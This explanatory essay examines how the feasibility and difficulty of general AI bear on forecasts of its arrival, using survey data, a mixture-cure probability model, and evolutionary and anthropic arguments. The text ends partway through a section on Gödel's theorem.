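# How the feasibility and difficulty of general AI bear on forecasts of its arrival

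## What do feasibility, difficulty and timelines mean for general AI?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers were trying to forecast its arrival before most of the field's methods existed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1970 I. J. Good projected an "intelligent machine" of roughly human ability for 1993, give or take ten years. Forecasts now come from surveys of researchers, online forecasting platforms and models of computing power, and they disagree by decades.

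Any forecast of when general AI will arrive depends on its feasibility and its difficulty. Feasibility is whether people can build general AI at all, by any route and at any date. Difficulty is how much research, computing power or discovery it will take if they can. People tend to confuse the two in conversation, so "possible" is heard as "soon" and "a long way off" as "perhaps never". The claim under test here treats the two separately. It holds that a person who learns more about AI may become more confident that general AI is achievable and yet expect it later.

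It is common, and not contradictory, to become surer that something will happen while also expecting it later. Suppose a customer half suspects that the courier has lost an overdue parcel. The courier then calls to say that it has turned up in a depot on the wrong continent. The customer is now surer that the parcel will come, but expects it later than before.

In Patel's late 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the remaining problems tractable and surmountable but still difficult. He guessed that it would be about a decade before AI agents could work like an employee or an intern. This one interview shows that a well-informed person can believe the problems are both solvable and difficult, but not that he has been moving towards that view. By contrast, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review by the careers-advice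 organisation 80,000 Hours, the heads of the leading AI companies grew more confident of rapid progress in early 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cut his estimate from about ten years to between three and five within a few months.

### Four senses of "feasible"

In the widest sense, a general AI is "feasible" if physics and logic permit it. What they permit does not change over time, so feasibility in this sense does not help predict when general AI will arrive.

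For general AI to be possible in practice as well as in principle, people must at some point be able to muster the computing power, data, money and knowledge needed to build it. Simulating a human brain particle by particle, for example, might be physically possible even if nobody ever manages to take the necessary measurements. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the number of interacting particles at roughly 10<sup>26</sup>. Someone would have to specify their starting state, along with the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith believe general AI is mathematically impossible, but their argument is more about practice than principle. They are materialists who deny that anyone can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a system like the human mind. They do not claim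 that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable once its equations were known.

Much of the public argument concerns a narrower question, whether the present route leads to general AI. Many people take that route to be scaling up large language models, which learn by predicting text. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, define it more broadly to include more computation and data, the learning and search that make use of them, new algorithms that use them more efficiently, and the tools and software that developers build around the models. On their account, the route could fail either because progress slows to a crawl indefinitely or because a rival approach replaces it. Neither failure would show that general AI is impossible in practice, let alone in principle.

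In 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered general AI feasible but not through language models alone. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), he thinks that models which write one word-fragment after another cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he proposes a different design. He also said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. A reader who knows only his view of language models could wrongly conclude that he thinks general AI is infeasible.

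In the last sense, "feasible" means possible now. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used this sense in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in late 2023. They counted each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year "if they chose to". Unlike possibility in principle, feasibility in this sense can change from one year to the next, so it makes sense to ask when a task will become feasible.

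None of the four is about adoption, the spread of a technology through the economy once it exists. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both of their questions about human-level performance. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, though the two thresholds look nearly identical.

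Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. One explanation they consider is that some respondents took the question about occupations to be about adoption, despite its wording. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in a review for the research organisation RAND. They describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question expressly excluded deployment.

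Adoption can lag far behind a technology's arrival. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that software spreads faster, and that very capable AI might help with its own deployment. So a computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

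### Three measures of difficulty

Difficulty also needs a unit, which could be the total years of skilled research still needed to reach general AI, the computing power required, or the number of discoveries still missing. A forecaster can think general AI is easy by one measure and hard by another. For example, enough computing power may soon be available even though nobody knows how to use it to build general AI.

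Computing power is the easiest to measure, which is partly why forecasters favor it. But the amount required falls as algorithms improve. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computation needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for these improvements. They still have to estimate how much of it general AI needs. A common yardstick is the computing power of the human brain, but estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters assume, without having demonstrated it, that matching the brain's computation would lead to matching its intelligence.

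It is harder to estimate how long missing discoveries will take, even for someone who has correctly identified all of them. Karpathy's list of what agents lack includes continual learning, the ability to be told something and remember it. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that he had no idea whether that would take five, ten or fifty years. Karpathy answered that his estimate of about a decade was a feeling, averaged from fifteen years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

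Researchers do not agree on which input has mattered most so far. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how progress over the past decade would have differed with only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that all five had mattered substantially, but that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. These results call for some caution. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because an implausible number answered that progress would have been entirely unaffected or entirely lost.

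One could treat feasibility as part of difficulty by defining an impossible project as one that needs unlimited work. This works mathematically because the expected completion date moves later as the required work grows, and in the limit it never comes. Whether a project is possible in practice also depends on how much work it needs, since even a finite amount is out of reach if it is more than humanity will ever be able to do.

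There are still good reasons to distinguish feasibility from difficulty. More money and chips shorten a hard project but cannot make an impossible one succeed. Landgrebe and Smith draw this distinction when they write that general AI is "not merely distant or difficult", and that their argument has nothing to do with computing speed or hardware. The two questions also depend on different evidence. A rising trend in training computation bears on how soon a hard project might finish, but it would be irrelevant if there were a sound argument that no adequate model of the mind can exist.

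Merging feasibility and difficulty into a single scale from "easy" to "impossible" would also prejudge the claim under test. Anyone who became surer that general AI is achievable would move away from "impossible", and so towards an earlier date. The scale could not describe the customer with the parcel, or a person who learns in the same week that an obstacle can be overcome and that there are more obstacles than anyone had thought.

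### Timelines and the choice to build

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which general AI arrives. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI will have arrived. Two forecasters can share a median even if one is nearly certain of the decade in which it will arrive and the other would not be surprised if it arrived next year or next century.

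The overdue parcel shows the difference between a conditional and an unconditional timeline. The customer's conditional timeline assumes that the parcel will come, so it spreads all of the probability over possible delivery days. The unconditional timeline drops that assumption and gives some probability to the parcel never arriving, which makes its median later than the conditional one. If the customer thinks the parcel is more likely lost than not, the unconditional timeline has no median, because there is no day by which the customer thinks delivery is at least 50% likely.

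The courier's call from the distant depot makes "never" less likely, which moves the unconditional median earlier. It also moves the likely delivery days back, which moves both medians later. Whether the unconditional median ends up earlier or later depends on which effect is larger.

Published forecasts do not always make clear whether they assume that general AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but not that HLMI arrives. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers. A gamma curve always approaches 100% probability over time, so it implies that HLMI will eventually arrive even if the respondent saw a real chance that it never would. The 2047 median is therefore closer to a forecast conditional on arrival than it appears.

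The arrival date of general AI depends not only on feasibility and difficulty but also on whether people choose to build it and how hard they try. Grace and colleagues excluded this choice from their questions about single tasks by telling respondents to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to." But it affects actual timelines, because funders can lose interest, as they did in the slumps known as AI winters, and governments can intervene. Shah and colleagues rely on a study that found training runs could keep growing to 2030 within technical limits, but only if developers are ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The study judged such spending plausible, and the incentive is large, since pay for human labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output.

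Forecasts can also influence the choice. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would grow steadily. Gordon Moore came to describe it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because firms feared falling behind the predicted pace.

Choice governs whether and when general AI is built, whereas adoption is what happens to it afterwards. General AI might never arrive because nobody can build it, or because the people who could build it permanently choose not to. A forecaster who assigns some probability to "never" should say how much belongs to each reason, since evidence about brains and algorithms bears on the first and evidence about politics and money bears on the second.

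### Which general AI?

All of these answers depend on what counts as general AI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes an imaginary company that releases a human-level AI for the public to try. When the system fails a tester's tasks, its makers reply that it is human-level and that most people would fail them too. The example shows the difference between being as good as a person and being able to do anything a person can learn to do, which researchers often treat as the same thing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because there is no agreed population of humans to compare with, set of tasks or way of adding up abilities. This objection is hard to answer if the definition must be mathematically precise, but forecasters can use a less precise one, provided that they state a threshold and keep to it.

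In practice, forecasters use many definitions of general AI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a lower bar for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than Grace and colleagues did. Other forecasters try to predict when systems will match top experts, or when "transformative AI", which they define by its effect on the world, will arrive.

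| Term | What the system must do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while acting with a high degree of autonomy | Unclear |
| HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Yes, where a profession needs it |
| HLMI in Grace and colleagues' survey | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
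| "Exceptional AGI" in Shah and colleagues' paper | Match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Transformative AI | Change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | The test is the effect, not the task |

The two definitions of HLMI cause particular confusion. A machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition by matching an ordinary practitioner in most professions, yet still be far from outperforming every worker at every task, as the newer definition requires. A report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted by language models and checked by researchers, at one point pairs the older definition with dates from the newer survey. Anyone who relied on that passage would think the dates were for reaching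 a moderate standard, when they were for reaching a very high one.

If general AI means a single system that handles many kinds of task without special training for each, as some researchers use the term, then it arrived some years ago. Shah and colleagues credit GPT-4 and its contemporaries with basic competence in coding, mathematics and reading images, often without task-specific training. Current systems fall short on stricter tests. Sarma and colleagues report one that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, on which GPT-4 scored only 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI is stricter still, because "every task" includes installing the electrical wiring in a new house.

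A percentage of that kind is a poor guide to how far current systems are from general AI, because AI systems are uneven, expert in one field and weak in the next. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to general AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. Forecasting platforms have a related problem, because their questions need criteria that a judge can check. Such criteria tend to make the target narrower and easier to reach than general AI itself, and so to make the forecast date earlier even if no one has changed their mind about AI.

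## How do feasibility and timing combine in one forecast?

General AI can arrive by a given year only if it arrives at all. So the probability that it arrives by year t is the probability that it ever arrives, times the probability that it arrives by t on the assumption that it does:

P(arrival by t) = P(arrival ever) × P(arrival by t, given arrival)

The left-hand side is the unconditional timeline, and the last factor is the conditional one. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every forecaster with consistent beliefs, even one who thinks the two factors depend on each other.

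Someone who gives general AI a 70% chance of ever arriving cannot give it more than a 70% chance of arriving by any date. The unconditional median is the date by which the overall chance of arrival reaches 50%. On that date, the conditional timeline, which assumes that general AI will eventually arrive, must reach 50% divided by the chance that it ever arrives. In this example, that is about 71%. If the chance that it ever arrives is below 50%, the forecast has no median date.

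The first factor cannot be higher than the probability that general AI is feasible, but it can be lower, because people may choose not to build general AI or a catastrophe may stop them.

### The same formula in medicine

Medical statisticians have used this formula since the 1940s, under the name of the mixture cure model. Ordinary survival analysis studies how long patients go before some event, such as a relapse, and assumes that every patient would have the event eventually. That assumption fails when a treatment cures some of them. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the model as

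S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S<sub>u</sub>(t)

Here S(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t, p is the share whom the treatment did not cure, and S<sub>u</sub>(t) is the share of those uncured patients who have not relapsed by time t. Over time S<sub>u</sub>(t) falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − p, the share who were cured. The share who have relapsed by time t is p × (1 − S<sub>u</sub>(t)), the same product as in the formula for general AI. Relapse corresponds to arrival, and a cured patient to a future in which general AI never comes. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) describes a cured patient's time to relapse as infinite.

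A hospital can estimate p from hundreds of patients, but the arrival of general AI is a single event that will either happen or not. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues advise that even in medicine, the model describes shares of a population and should not be used to decide which individuals are cured. A forecaster of general AI has to estimate p from arguments about brains, algorithms and politics. The formula keeps the forecast consistent but cannot show that p is right.

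Large numbers of patients do not help much if the study ends too early, because a patient who is still well may be cured or may not have relapsed yet. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The full curve is flat for more than a year at the end, which suggests that some patients are long-term survivors. When the researchers cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling.

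The opposite mistake is also possible. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients, none of them cured, whose risk of relapse rose and fell in waves. When they ended the follow-up during a lull, the curves looked flat, the standard tests indicated both a real plateau and a long enough follow-up, and the fitted model put the cured share at about 55%. When they extended the follow-up to the next lull, the estimate dropped to about 25%. They concede that the wave looks contrived, but argue that the data contain no information about what happens after the last observation. Similarly, the decades without general AI are what we would expect whether nobody can build it or it is merely hard to build, and an AI winter could look like a permanent plateau.

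Putter and Andersen criticise cure models mainly for how they handle patients who die of something else. Such patients never relapse, but it would be odd to call them cured. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. In a cure model that ignored those deaths, patients over 30 appeared slightly more likely to be cured, although the difference was not statistically significant. When Putter and Andersen treated death as a separate outcome, they found that the older patients died in remission at about twice the rate of the younger ones. A permanent ban on general AI, or a war that ended the research, would be equivalent to death in remission. A forecaster who expects either may have a low p without doubting that general AI is feasible.

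### Surer and later at once

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster is 60% confident that general AI is feasible and gives a median arrival time of 20 years if it is. After studying the subject, the forecaster is 95% confident that it is feasible, but the conditional median is now 40 years. For simplicity, assume that people will certainly build general AI if they can, so the probability that it is feasible equals the probability that it eventually arrives.

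Suppose also that, if general AI is feasible, its chance of arriving in a given year, provided it has not arrived before, is the same every year. This chance is called the hazard rate. A conditional median of 20 years then implies a hazard rate of about 3.4% a year, and a median of 40 years implies about 1.7%. If the conditional median is m years, the conditional probability of arrival within t years is 1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup>. For the first forecast, the conditional probability of arrival within ten years is 29.3%. Multiplying this by the 60% probability that general AI is feasible gives an overall probability of 17.6%.

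| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 17.6% | 15.1% |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 28% |
| Within 50 years | 49% | 55% |
| Within 100 years | 58% | 78% |
| Ever | 60% | 95% |
| Conditional median | 20 years | 40 years |
| Unconditional median | about 52 years | about 43 years |

The two unconditional curves cross at about 31 years, where both are near 40%. The forecaster now thinks general AI is less likely than before to arrive within any period shorter than that, and more likely to arrive within any longer one.

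The conditional median has doubled, yet the unconditional median is about nine years closer because the ceiling rose from 60% to 95%. With a ceiling of 60%, the unconditional median falls where the conditional timeline reaches 83%, which takes more than two and a half times as long as reaching the conditional median. With a ceiling of 95%, it falls where the conditional timeline reaches only 53%.

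If this forecaster says "my timeline got longer", that is true of the conditional median but false of the unconditional one. The unconditional dates also moved in different directions. The date by which the forecaster sees a 25% chance of arrival moved from about 16 years away to about 18, while the 50% date moved closer. Before learning, the forecaster saw no date with a 75% chance of arrival, and now there is one about 90 years away. The forecaster therefore now considers arrival less likely within the next decade but more likely within the next century.

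The fall in the unconditional median depends on the forecaster's initial confidence. If that confidence had been 65% or higher, with everything else the same, the unconditional median would have moved later as well. At 90%, it would have moved from about 23 years to about 43.

The constant hazard is used for convenience, and a forecaster who expects computing power to keep growing might prefer a rising one. It also applies only if general AI will eventually arrive. Each year without it is some evidence that it never will, and this evidence matters most to people who already had doubts. After 20 years with no arrival and no other news, the forecaster's original 60% probability that general AI will ever arrive would fall to about 43%, while the revised 95% would fall only to about 93%.

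### An expert panel that asked both questions

Most surveys ask only when general AI will arrive, but one recent panel asked separately whether it would arrive and when. That panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of very accurate forecasts, mostly on near-term political and economic questions.

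The organisers invited prominent people, but those who accepted did not perfectly represent those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such gaps, which changed the results little.

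LEAP also pays for accuracy, with scoring rules that give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Payment only gives them that reason on questions that resolve fairly soon, because a forecast about 2050 won't affect anyone's reward for a long time. The organisers include near-term questions partly to check whether accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run.

LEAP's panel answered a two-part question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists first gave the probability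 that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

The median expert put the first probability at 80%. On the assumption that it would happen, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives the unconditional forecast:

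| By | Chance, if agreed before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year when the conditional timeline reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That probability is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median is around 2057.

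Readers can easily miss the difference between 2050 and 2057. The institute's heading for this result reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below. Someone who read only the heading would think that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, but their answers imply a chance of about 40%.

The gap widens when the first factor is smaller. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the next round of the survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event occurred, experts thought there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. The unconditional chance by 2035 is then about 31%.

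These products are all approximate because they multiply one panel median by another. The formula is exact for a single forecaster, but the median answers to the two questions may come from different panelists. For example, a hypothetical panel of three might give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. Their chances of arrival by 2050, given arrival before 2100, might be 50%, 30% and 80%, in some order.

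| Panelist's chance of AGI before 2100 | First pairing: by 2050, if it arrives | Unconditional | Second pairing: by 2050, if it arrives | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 48% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| 95% | 80% | 76% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 50% | 47.5% |

In both pairings, the panel medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the unconditional chances is 30% in one case and 47.5% in the other. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested a similar cause for apparent contradictions between AI forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Medians do not add and subtract as averages do, so a group's medians can contradict each other even if each member's forecasts are consistent.

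The remedy is to multiply each panelist's own answers to get an unconditional timeline, then take the median or average of those timelines. This can't be done from published medians alone. Combining the answers first could cause a substantial error, since Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The derived figures of 20%, 40% and 60% are therefore rough. The superforecasters, who gave the same 80% but a conditional median of 2047, would have an unconditional median a few years earlier than the experts' if their answers were similarly spread.

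The remaining 20% combines the experts' probability that AGI is infeasible with the probability of other outcomes. These include AGI that arrives in 2130, a ban that lasts for the rest of the century, a system that only a government may use, one that costs ten times as much as a human worker, and one that half of the panel does not consider to be AGI. Two panelists might both answer 80%, one because they see a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and the other because they see a 20% chance that it takes until the next century, and their answers would not show this difference.

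### What to do with "never"

Müller and Bostrom let respondents rule out arrival in a different way. In 2012 and 2013, they asked by what year respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, which they defined as a machine that matches a typical human in most professions. For each probability, respondents could choose a year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The 170 respondents gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

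Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% probability, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Someone who ticked "never" for 90% believes the chance of HLMI ever arriving is below 90%, but may still expect it within decades. On this reading, about 16% of respondents put that chance below 90%, and only 4% put it below 50%.

If the other respondents' dates reflected their beliefs, more than four in five thought that HLMI was at least 90% likely to arrive eventually. Greater certainty that it will arrive could move such confident people's unconditional median only slightly earlier, unlike in the 60%-to-95% illustration. The sample was hardly neutral, though, since 72 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences devoted to general AI. The answers were also not wholly consistent, as nearly 18% of respondents said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but just over 1% ticked "never"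 for even a 10% chance of its arrival.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their published averages. A mean has to exclude them because "never" has no finite date, but a median can include them by ranking "never" after the latest year. Suppose seven people answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2080, never and never. The median is 2060, but it becomes 2050 if the last two answers are dropped. If four of the seven had said "never", the median would be "never", and dropping those answers would hide the majority view.

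It is not entirely clear whether Müller and Bostrom's medians omit these answers, as their means do. If they do, the effect on the 50% date is slight, because only seven answers are missing. For the 90% date, including the 28 missing answers would move the median from the 50th percentile of the dated answers to about the 60th, so the true median would probably be later than 2075.

Dropping "never" answers can distort a survey much more when many people give them. Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty of them, or 41%, said "never". Dropping these answers would raise the share who expected such machines within 50 years from 19% to 32%. The wording may partly explain why so many said "never", since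 "every other aspect" of human intelligence is a more demanding target than the ability to carry out most professions.

Some respondents say "never" even when a survey doesn't offer that option. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) treats any forecast of more than 5,000 years as meaning "never", and 15 of its 164 respondents gave at least one such answer. Some of them confirmed this meaning in a comment.

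Fitting a curve to a forecast can also remove any probability the forecaster gave to "never". Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves, which always approach 100%, and so in effect assumed that HLMI is feasible and that people will build it. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same kind of curve.

The problem would be hard to detect from the illustrative forecaster's answers alone. Before learning, this person gives general AI an 18% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 49% within 50, and never more than 60%, however long the period. A gamma curve of the kind used in those surveys can match all three answers to within about one percentage point. Its median, about 50 years, is also close to the forecaster's own 52. But the curve gives a probability of about 70% within 100 years, compared with the forecaster's 58%, and keeps rising towards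 certainty. Answers that reach only 50 years ahead therefore cannot distinguish a forecast that levels off from one that keeps rising slowly. To learn which one a respondent has in mind, a researcher has to ask directly for the chance that general AI ever arrives.

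## What is the evidence that general AI can be built at all?

A forecaster cannot estimate the chance that general AI ever arrives without some view on whether people can build it. The main reason for thinking that they can is that human brains already have general intelligence. In steps, the argument is:

1. People have general intelligence because of what their brains do.
2. Brains are physical systems, so physical processes are enough to produce general intelligence.
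3. A machine can carry out the same processes, or different ones that achieve the same results.
4. A machine could therefore have general intelligence.

The machine need not copy the brain, just as an aeroplane need not flap its wings. It need not be conscious either, because the definition of general AI covers only what a system can do. The argument shows that general AI is possible in principle, but not that it is possible in practice.

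Critics reject different parts of this argument. Dualists believe the mind is not physical, though they have to explain why injuries and anaesthetics alter thinking so reliably. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that a computer can match everything a mind does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that explicit rules could capture human know-how. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reject only the third step. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues are willing to treat cognition as a form of computation and deny only that engineers can reproduce it by training on data.

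### The argument from evolution

Some philosophers and technologists use evolution to argue that general AI is possible in practice too. David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution could do this, people can probably do it too, and before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before anyone built an aeroplane.

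Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that these arguments also require that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. They describe two scenarios. In one, simple designs for intelligence are plentiful, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> develops human-level intelligence.

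People would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether that was likely or very unlikely, because otherwise they would not be there to ask. Similarly, someone who interviewed only lottery winners would learn that winning is possible but nothing about the odds. Our existence therefore shows that general intelligence is possible, but it is little evidence of how difficult it is to produce. This problem is easy to miss in Moravec's comparison with flight, because flight evolved several times, while human-level intelligence, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once.

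Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers might find it hard to build. Shulman and Bostrom note that inferring easy engineering from easy evolution relies on optimism about human ingenuity, which needs separate support. Someone with enough of that optimism would not need the evolutionary argument at all. Engineers could instead rerun evolution on computers, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward simulation would need more computing power than another century of Moore's Law could supply.

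### What can we infer from our own existence?

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence about the odds. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that people should take their own existence as a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist.

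Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%. If you also accept self-indication, you started out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

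Self-sampling gives no reason to prefer either the scenario where intelligence evolves easily or the one where it rarely evolves, because every intelligent being in both lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Self-indication favours easy evolution by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that scenario contains so many more observers like us. Almost no evidence could outweigh that factor, which some people will take as a reason to distrust self-indication. Self-indication also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

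### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

A forecaster who rejects self-indication can still learn something from evolutionary history. Any step that human intelligence required must have happened at least once among our ancestors, however unlikely it was. But our existence does not require the same ability to have evolved again in another line of animals, so if it did, that is evidence that the ability was not very hard to evolve.

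Several kinds of animal provide evidence that general AI can be built, because they evolved some intelligent abilities separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

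These animals show that evolving a fairly clever brain from a primitive nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck. Getting from there to human intelligence may still have taken such luck, since no other surviving species has done it. But humans may have prevented that by wiping out close relatives and occupying the niche. In slides on the subject, Shulman adds the possibility that our wormlike ancestor had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Octopuses and crows would have inherited the same luck, so we could not tell from their intelligence how rare that luck was. A clever animal may also have a kind of intelligence that cannot be extended to the human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that do not carry over to other tasks.

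The time that evolution took to produce human intelligence is also evidence about how hard it was to evolve. Suppose that it required n hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing them all within time t is then proportional to t<sup>n</sup>, so among planets where intelligence evolves within the habitable period T, the share where it has evolved by time t is (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years left, so intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through.

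| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets where intelligence appears at least as early as on Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom quote the 21% figure for seven steps from the economist Robin Hanson, and the other rows use the same formula. With a hundred hard steps, intelligence would almost certainly have appeared much closer to the deadline, so there were probably only a few.

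The physicist Brandon Carter drew a less encouraging conclusion from similar dates. He saw no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to a planet's habitable lifetime. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early, but it did not. Carter inferred that the typical time is probably far longer, and that Earth was lucky. The two arguments are compatible, because a few hard steps are enough to make intelligence very rare.

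For general AI, where the hard steps fell matters more than how many there were, because engineers do not have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. The same model implies that more than one hard step is very unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. However, if nervous systems evolve quickly but most designs cannot be extended to the human level, intelligence will be rare and the dates of the evolutionary steps will not reveal it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption, the evolutionary record gives mixed and perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

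### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He showed how to construct such a statement, which in effect means "the rules cannot prove this statement." If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove it, so it is true.

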